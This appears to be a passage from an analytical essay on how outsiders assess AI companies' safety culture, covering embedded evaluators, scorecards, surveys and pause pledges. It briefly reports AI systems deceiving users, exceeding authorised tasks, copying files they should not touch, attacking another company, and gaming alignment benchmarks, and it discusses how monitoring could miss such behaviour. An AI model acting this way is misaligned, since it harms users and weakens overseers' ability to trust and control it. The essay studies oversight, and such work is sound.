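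Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards. It can require the team to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR may tell readers how much access it really had and whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. At the lowest of its three levels, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish.

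Two recent METR reports show why such terms matter, although Anthropic had wider powers over both. On 20 October METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models would act against people's intentions. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, but it did not trust Anthropic's methods to detect a high risk. After seeing private examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

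In the other report, on research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. So it allowed severe criticism of its safeguards to be published but withheld details that could help competitors. This fits its stated reason for redacting, though two reports are too few to establish a pattern.

A sympathetic observer would conclude that Anthropic has let critics in and given up the power to silence them, though no law required it to. A sceptic would answer, as Gyges does, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The main test will come when METR wants to publish something embarrassing that Anthropic considers confidential. Outsiders can already apply a smaller test by checking whether Anthropic follows METR's recommendation to publish four pieces of information it had redacted from its own risk report.

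### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each has a separate agreement. Two of these agreements appear below, beside METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
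|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Conversations with staff | Encouraged | With staff on an approved list; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Not mentioned in the terms Transluce published |
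| Redaction | Anthropic may require it, within agreed categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Findings from conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

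Apollo Research's terms come from *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and expects to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

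OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. Computer security researchers often agree to such delays because attackers could exploit an unrepaired flaw. That reason hardly applies to a finding that managers ignore warnings, since publishing it would give attackers little help. A delay might still spare the company embarrassment during a launch.

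The assessors themselves do not describe this access as what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Nightingale's researchers warned in December that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

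Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he thinks OpenAI may be retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors may ask to speak to more people. Evidence of whether OpenAI is retreating should come fairly soon, because Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the two organisations have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027. If OpenAI has not widened access by then, it will be harder to explain the limits as caution about a first attempt.

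### Whether assessors would notice a poor culture

None of these agreements includes an assessment of safety culture. METR's own proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, doesn't include one either. It covers whether models are misaligned, whether they could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. Amodei's pledge comes closer, because checking whether a company follows its safety practices means checking part of its culture.

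Assessors will probably learn something about safety culture even when they are studying something else. Suppose a monitor flags an AI agent that has copied files it should not have touched. Assessors can see from the records whether anyone opened the alert, how long that took and whether the same thing happened again. Forty unopened alerts would be better evidence of how much priority a company gives safety than most questionnaires.

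Assessors find it harder to use what staff tell them. If several OpenAI researchers told Apollo that a manager had dismissed the alerts as a nuisance, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could prove it another way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. This kind of rule protects the company from gossip. But at Boeing, interviews exposed the gap between policy and practice, and a rule requiring Boeing's confirmation would have blocked much of what employees said.

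The approved list may also leave out the employees with the most to report, and a worried engineer who approaches Apollo has to accept that OpenAI will hear of the contact before any serious conversation. Apollo could reduce both problems by choosing interviewees at random from the staff directory and publishing how many of them OpenAI declined to approve.

### The case for independent standards

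With terms this different, comparing a clean report from one company with a critical report from another reveals little about which company is more careful. Suppose METR finds three serious lapses in a year at Anthropic and Transluce finds none in six weeks at OpenAI. Anthropic would look worse even if it were more careful, just as hospital wards that report more errors can look more dangerous than they are.

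OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist, though some groundwork has been done. Transluce will document its conditions according to AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every assessor did so, readers could at least tell which reports can fairly be compared. A standard that covered safety culture would also have to specify who chooses the interviewees, whether managers learn their names, and whether assessors may publish what they hear without the company's confirmation.

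Evaluators' independence also needs a standard. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Accenture, a consulting firm and another of Anthropic's evaluators, is harder to reconcile with the requirement because Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic would prefer that the money come from a pooled fund or the government, but neither option exists yet.

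Gyges would apply the stricter rules for financial auditors, who have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Strict rules would make assessors hard to find, since few people outside this circle know enough about advanced AI to assess it. Judging culture requires less of that expertise, so a specialist in hospital or airline safety could conduct the interviews, with METR's staff on hand to explain the technical points.

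In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence made public, since a field cannot develop standards if it relies on judgements nobody else can examine. This applies the criteria-first argument to auditors. The argument is strong on whether a model is safe but weaker on a company's conduct, because an auditor can already verify whether a company read its alerts, kept its promises or punished a critic.

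### What a sound staff survey would need

Staff can give evidence about a company's safety culture without waiting for an auditor, but few sound surveys of them exist, and the AI Safety Index had none to draw on. One figure that has circulated comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the survey's finding that 82% of AI workers had kept a concern to themselves in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Mousicos doesn't say how many people responded or how the agency found them.

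Without those two facts, the percentage cannot support any conclusion about AI companies. "AI workers" might be researchers at OpenAI or people who add chatbots to shopping websites. If the agency recruited through social media, people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The question also combined concerns about safety, capability and accuracy, so it would count someone who once doubted a sales claim. It apparently set no time limit either, so someone who stayed silent once in a ten-year career would count the same as someone who did so every week.

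A sound survey would invite all the technical staff at each company, or a random sample drawn from a complete list. Like the survey suggested above for the EU's code, it would ask whether they had a safety concern in the past year and whether they raised it. It would also ask what happened next. The organisers would publish the questions, the number of people invited and the number who replied for each company.

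The survey would also need enough replies to compare companies. Suppose 80% of employees with a concern raise it at one company and 70% at another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need replies from about 290 employees with a concern at each company. If only a third of staff had a concern, the organisers would need nearly 900 replies per company, more than some developers could supply. A survey of the whole industry would need far fewer replies, but it could not rank companies.

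Even with a perfect sample, people who fear retaliation may not believe a promise of anonymity. A survey method called randomised response partly addresses this. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. Nobody can be certain what an individual "yes" means, but the total is still informative. If 60% answer "yes" to having hidden a safety concern, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20% of staff have hidden a concern. With these figures, the survey needs six times as many replies as a direct question would to be equally precise.

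### Departures and whistleblowers

People who leave a company can speak more freely about its culture, and some have. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it.

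On a reading that favours OpenAI, Leike lost an ordinary argument over scarce chips and soon joined a competitor, Anthropic. On another, the company let a safety promise lapse once its products needed the same chips. Records of what the team requested and received would largely settle the question, which makes this complaint easier to check than most complaints about culture. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, the public resignation letter described constant pressure to set aside what matters most but identified no decision that an outsider could look up.

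The number of public critics is a poor measure of safety culture, because companies influence who speaks. The month Leike resigned, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and the company released former staff from the promise. Altman's reply may be true, but a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. It would help to know how many people signed and who approved the clause.

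Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement despite expecting to lose most of the family's wealth. That willingness to lose money gives Kokotajlo's testimony more weight than an anonymous complaint, though it shows only that Kokotajlo was sincere. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to protect people who warn about risks. The four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while the one who still worked at Google DeepMind signed openly. The four anonymous signatures are hard to reconcile with a workplace where people felt free to speak, though one open signature does not prove that Google DeepMind treated critics better.

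### The model OpenAI held back

Managers reveal most about their priorities when safety conflicts with something else they want. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

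This looks like the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company had a finished product and strong competitors but gave up a launch because of a safety test. However, a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have withheld it too. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and another such incident could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision may have cost it only weeks of sales from its best model.

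An outsider would most want to know whether OpenAI wrote down the standard before it saw the results. If it did, and managers followed it against the wishes of the sales staff, the episode resembles an error budget that worked. If managers decided case by case, they might decide differently when a competitor is ahead. It would also help to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the same tests at the same pass mark and, if so, how OpenAI got it to pass. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks.

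Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. For a company racing its competitors, that could be a larger sacrifice than delaying one launch, or a small one if engineers needed the time for repairs anyway or moved the idle chips to other projects. The companies could show how large the sacrifice was by publishing how long each slowdown lasted and how much computing power they left unused. An embedded assessor could verify those figures without revealing how the training works.

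### The pledges to pause

Although OpenAI was holding a model back, the reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

Anthropic made the most conspicuous change. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were not ready for a more dangerous model. From October 2024, an exception allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

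OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave related reasons in the 2025 versions of their frameworks. In April, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, because its own precautions would then reduce the overall danger less. It promised to announce any such change, to relax safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind wrote in February that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. Axios gives no explanation from Meta.

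The companies' reasoning is somewhat persuasive. If five developers are equally close to a dangerous capability, one company's pause barely delays it, and that company loses influence over the others. A promise that managers don't expect to keep is also worse than no promise, because regulators and the public may rely on it, so on this reading the companies became more honest.

The opposing reading is that the companies withdrew their promises as keeping them became harder. Competition cannot fully explain a change in 2026, because Anthropic already had competitors when it first published its policy in 2023, and by late 2024 the policy made allowance for careless ones. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It could reply that in 2023 it hoped other companies or governments would follow its example, and that too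 few did.

Internal forecasts from early 2026 would help decide between these readings. If managers expected to reach a threshold within the year without the safeguards the old policy required, they probably removed the pledge because it was about to bind them. If they expected to meet the old requirements comfortably, the argument about competitors is more credible. Future conduct would also help, since a company that objects only to pausing alone should accept a pause that its main competitors also accept and that outsiders can verify. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down together, so if competitors agree to terms and Anthropic refuses them, its stated reason for dropping the pledge will look much weaker.

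OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Anthropic's because it describes a specific event. OpenAI has promised to announce any decision to relax a safeguard because of a competitor, and an embedded assessor could compare those announcements with the safeguards in use. The clause still leaves OpenAI to judge whether relaxing the safeguard would increase the overall risk.

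## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares nine attempts to assess the safety of a system, the culture of the organisation behind it, or both. One of them is SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Some of the criteria concern culture, including speak-up culture, which means conditions in which staff can report safety concerns, expect action and do not fear retaliation.

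| Case | Safety criterion | Taken as culture | Proxy | Who holds the evidence | Checked against outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals | No agreed error rate | Willingness to report mistakes | Number of incident reports | Hospitals and regulators | Yes, with almost no link to death rates |
| American nuclear plants | Limits on added deaths, and a benchmark for core damage | Traits such as management commitment | Staff questionnaire | Plant owners, the industry's safety body and the NRC | Yes, with modest links to performance |
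| Boeing review | About one catastrophic failure of each kind per billion flight hours | Reason's four parts, plus an "informed culture" | Interviews, surveys and documents | Boeing, its unions and the FAA | No |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | None; the test reports a rate without a limit | Nothing, though some indexes grade companies partly on test scores | Share of runs in which an agent cheats | The tester | No |
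| Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research | A doubling in the pace of progress | Nothing directly | Combined benchmark scores | Anthropic, which showed METR | No |
| EU code of practice | Four listed risks, with a tolerance that each company sets | A "healthy risk culture" | Seven example indicators | Companies, and the AI Office on request | No |
| SaferAI's ratings | Each company's own, scored for how clearly it is stated | Leaders' tone, risk culture and speak-up culture | Wording of safety frameworks | Anyone | No |
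| AI Safety Index | Each reviewer's judgement | Reporting culture | Public record of disputes, exit agreements and leaks | Mostly public | No |
| Embedded assessors | No common standard | Nothing formally | Internal records and conversations | The company and its assessors | No |

Researchers have checked the proxy against outcomes in only two of these cases, and in hospitals it failed that check. In the AI cases, the public evidence consists largely of promises. Outsiders mostly cannot see evidence of what managers and staff do unless the company gives them access.

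### How far the scorecards agree

An assessor who has no outcomes to check scorecards against can still see whether they rank the same companies in the same order. SaferAI scores companies' written promises, while the Future of Life Institute also grades research, tests and conduct. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), was a website where Zach Stein-Perlman tracked what companies were doing about extreme risks. All three cover the five companies below.

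| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 1.32 (4th) | 5% (4th) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 2.01 (3rd) | 21% (2nd) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 0.65 (5th) | 3% (5th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. If n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks, the formula is:

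ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

SaferAI and the index give Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI the same ranks. Meta and Google DeepMind each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9

This apparently strong agreement rests on only five companies. Five of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so two random rankings would agree this well about 4% of the time. The result also depends on the edition of the index used. The Future of Life Institute's summer and winter 2025 editions both ranked xAI above Meta, by 0.07 points in the winter edition. With either edition, the correlation is 0.7, which random rankings would reach about 12% of the time.

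SaferAI's ratings and the index also covered different versions of Anthropic's policy, though both ranked the company first. SaferAI scored the version published in May 2025, which still contained the pledge to pause. The index's evidence runs to June 2026, after Anthropic had dropped the pledge.

The scorecards are also not independent. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. This borrowing does not fully explain the ranking, since the letter grades put the five companies in the same order even without the safety frameworks domain. Shared indicators also did not always lead to the same judgements. In winter 2025, the index's reviewers gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for their frameworks, whereas SaferAI scored them 34% and 20%.

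The largest disagreement is about Meta. SaferAI's study gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the version of AI Lab Watch it cites gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. In AI Lab Watch's category scores from July 2025, nearly half of its gap between the two companies comes from risk assessment, where Meta got 1% and Google DeepMind 29%, and about another quarter comes from safety research.

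SaferAI ignores research papers and reports on individual models because they may describe something a company did once and has since stopped doing. Meta does better than Google DeepMind on promises alone, with more explicit commitments to work out how its models could cause harm and to monitor them after release. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both scorecards could be right, since a company can test its models thoroughly but promise little.

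Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". Discussing the redesigned site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers but thought they were much better than nothing. Safety culture was not one of the site's seven categories, and Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

### What xAI's marks show about culture

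Ratings can agree on overall scores and still disagree on culture. Governance is the closest thing to culture that SaferAI and the index both score, and the correlation between their scores falls to 0.6 there. On governance, SaferAI ranks xAI third of the five and Google DeepMind last, while the index ranks Google DeepMind third and xAI last.

SaferAI gave xAI 50% for its leaders' tone, 50% for risk culture and 75% for speak-up culture. SaferAI based these scores on a few sentences in xAI's framework. The company writes that it "seriously considers safety and security", that it may survey employees about future developments in AI, and that whistleblowers who alert government agencies to imminent threats are protected.

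The Future of Life Institute looked for a public policy behind that last promise and found none. Using xAI's answers to an earlier survey, it scored the company's whistleblowing policy at 1.0 out of 10. The policy received zero on 21 of 29 items, including explicit protection for staff who report breaches of the company's safety framework. The reviewers gave xAI an F for governance.

OpenAI's marks are the reverse of xAI's. It got 25% from SaferAI for speak-up culture, but 5.4 out of 10 from the index for its whistleblowing policy, a separate document that SaferAI did not count. An assessor would conclude from SaferAI's marks that xAI's staff were better protected than OpenAI's, and from the index's marks that they were worse protected. Neither mark shows whether an engineer at either company would dare to speak up.

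A promise is also weak evidence if the company does not keep it. According to SaferAI's study, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results.

### When a proxy becomes a target

A proxy is most reliable when nobody gains by changing it. Once managers earn money or praise for a number, they may improve the number without improving what it stands for. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law.

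*Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a case from nuclear power. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, paid a contractor called the Shaw Group safety bonuses that depended on injury rates at three nuclear sites. Between 2004 and 2006, Shaw's safety manager, Walter Cardin, falsified those rates by underreporting the number and severity of injuries. Prosecutors presented evidence of more than 80 injuries that he had not properly recorded, including broken bones and torn ligaments. Shaw collected over $2.5 million in bonuses and later repaid twice that amount. In 2013, a judge sentenced Cardin to six and a half years in prison.

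Some workers testified that they had received proper treatment late or not at all. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, employees also became more reluctant to report injuries. Judged by the injury rate, the sites' safety culture would have looked good while it was getting worse. Medical records and injured workers contradicted the official figures, but the investigation took six years and covered more than 500,000 documents.

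Managers can also make a proxy misleading without lying. Kroll and colleagues warn of companies that carry out risk management as an end in itself, so that it no longer reduces risk. For example, an AI company could hold every meeting its framework requires without any of them changing a decision.

Among the AI proxies, the wording of safety frameworks is probably the easiest to game, because a company can add a sentence about speaking up with almost no effort. SaferAI acknowledges that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation. Companies outside the five leading developers got the highest score on 16 of its 65 criteria, possibly because they face less pressure to carry out what they write. One of them, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, as the study discloses. The Future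 of Life Institute calls stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for actual safety practice.

Counts of incidents and leaks can be gamed in the same way as Shaw's injury rates if regulators or investors treat a low count as good news. Once a pass mark on staff surveys matters, managers can game them by coaching staff or hinting at the right answer. Public benchmarks are easier to game than private tests such as Gray Swan's, because developers can train models on the public ones.

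A proxy is harder to game when faking it takes about as much sacrifice as doing the real thing. For example, postponing a profitable launch loses the company money whatever its motive. Gaming is also harder when someone outside the managers' control keeps a second record, as the doctors did at the nuclear sites, or when the company cannot predict what assessors will look at.

Embedded assessors could use that last idea to test whether a company actively looks for hidden faults, something *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors judge. They could slip 20 realistic but harmless alerts into a company's monitoring system over a year and record what happened to each. If staff could not tell the planted alerts from real ones, they would have to handle all of them well. If staff caught all 20, the assessors could be 95% confident that staff miss fewer than about 14% of such alerts. Staff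 might still close alerts quickly without investigating them, so the assessors would also have to read the records of what staff did.

### Testing the criteria-first argument

If the criteria-first argument is right, industries with numerical limits should have better measures of culture because of those limits. Nuclear power does have the best-tested measure in the table, but neither its staff questionnaire nor the Boeing panel's findings referred to a numerical limit. The nuclear researchers could test their questionnaire because they had 63 similar sites and a common set of records on shutdowns and inspections. Hospital researchers also had comparable data, in the form of death rates for many hospitals, and everyone agrees that avoidable deaths are bad. They could therefore show that reporting rates were a poor guide to safety even though no one had set a tolerable error rate.

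The argument's third step is that an assessor must know which harms count and how much risk of each is tolerable. Assessors can therefore separate these two requirements. To test a measure of culture, they need to agree on which outcomes are bad and observe enough of them, but they do not need to agree on how many are acceptable.

There are no such outcomes to count for the most severe AI harms, but a rough check is possible for lesser failures. With Gemini 4 Neon representing Google, Gray Swan's cheating test ranks OpenAI first, followed by Anthropic, Google and xAI. The index had ranked these companies in almost the same order in July, with a correlation of 0.8. But a random ranking of four companies would match the index at least this well one time in six, and the correlation drops to 0.6 if Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google instead. Several years of such results for a dozen companies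 would be much stronger evidence.

The argument also implies that assessors without a shared criterion will be unable to settle their disagreements. But the scorecards differ on Meta and xAI for a simpler reason. One counts only documents, while the others also count conduct, so two assessors who agree on how much risk is tolerable could still disagree about both companies.

The argument is stronger where a single practice reduces one harm and increases another, as when Mistral lets anyone download its models. Evidence about Mistral's staff would not settle whether that counts for or against its safety culture. Similar evidence would not settle whether a company's risk-taking is "excessive", the word used in the EU's indicator. Assessors cannot use the companies' own standards either, because SaferAI scored all twelve below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept.

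### Three uses of a culture measure

Whether an assessor needs an agreed criterion depends on what the measure is for. Suppose two AI companies each receive 10,000 alerts a year about the behaviour of their own AI agents (the figures are invented). Within a day, staff at the first open 99% of the alerts and staff at the second open 90%, up from 70% the year before.

**Tracking one organisation.** To say that the second company has improved, an assessor needs it to have kept the same monitoring system and the same definition of an alert, but nobody has to agree on a tolerable level of risk. A company can, however, change the standard it is measured against. SaferAI found that xAI's final framework of August 2025 had dropped capability thresholds that appeared in its draft. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Anyone who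 compared the two versions could see that the standard had weakened, whatever they thought the right threshold was.

**Comparing several organisations.** The first company looks better than the second if their monitors flag similar things. If the first company's monitor raises an alert whenever an agent misspells a file name, opening 99% of alerts means little. Assessors therefore need a shared list of harms and definition of a serious alert. They also need to agree on how much each harm matters, but only if the companies do well on different harms.

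**Judging whether any organisation is safe enough** requires a criterion that specifies both a harm and a tolerance for how often it occurs. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is a sign of something that will cause serious damage unless someone acts within a day, and that staff are as likely to miss these alerts as any others. The first company leaves 100 alerts unopened a year, so it can expect to miss a serious one about once in ten years. The second leaves 1,000 unopened a year and can expect to miss one every year. Once in ten years may be acceptable if the damage is a deleted database, but it is surely too often if the damage is an AI system escaping human control. Assessors cannot determine what rate is acceptable by studying the culture more closely.

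Scorecards encourage readers to make this last judgement without giving them enough information to do so. Anthropic ranks first on all three, with 34%, a C+ and 27%, but ranking first does not make it safe. A reader asked what a score of 100% on AI Lab Watch would mean, and the published discussion contains no answer. SaferAI does define 100%, as meeting a criterion to the highest possible standard. It calculates that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, but nobody can convert that score into a probability of disaster.

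### The best case for starting with process

People who would measure habits before outcomes can accept all this and still doubt that it makes sense to wait for criteria. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, consider fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic for AI and would instead regulate how companies manage its risks. They think AI is too varied for prescriptive rules, according to a summary in the Society for Risk Analysis's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). A medical chatbot, a coding agent and a model that helps biologists would need different limits, and regulators would have to revise those limits as the systems changed. But looking for, reporting and fixing faults is useful for all three.

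A criterion also depends on the people who apply it. Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the danger may lie in how components and people interact. Their example is a new subsystem that Boeing added to the 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But it worked differently in the MAX, and nobody told the pilots about key differences. Aviation already had its numerical target, but it lacked someone with the standing to ask whether evidence from one aircraft applied to another. An assessor could have checked whether anyone had that standing without knowing the target.

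People who disagree about how much risk is tolerable can still agree on some faults in a company's process. SaferAI scored all twelve companies at 10% or lower on committing to a process for finding kinds of risk not yet identified. Someone who worries about extinction and someone who worries about biased hiring software can both see that as a weakness. They can also agree that a company should not hide its test results or punish people who report problems.

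The main weakness of this view is that good habits work by correcting mistakes, so people have to notice the mistakes and survive them. According to SaferAI's study, older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents, whereas some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. A company could also investigate every alert, welcome every critic and then decide, openly and after careful discussion, to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe. An assessor who measured only its habits would rate it excellent. Because the company was open, outsiders could see the decision and object to it, but they would need their own view of how much risk is tolerable.
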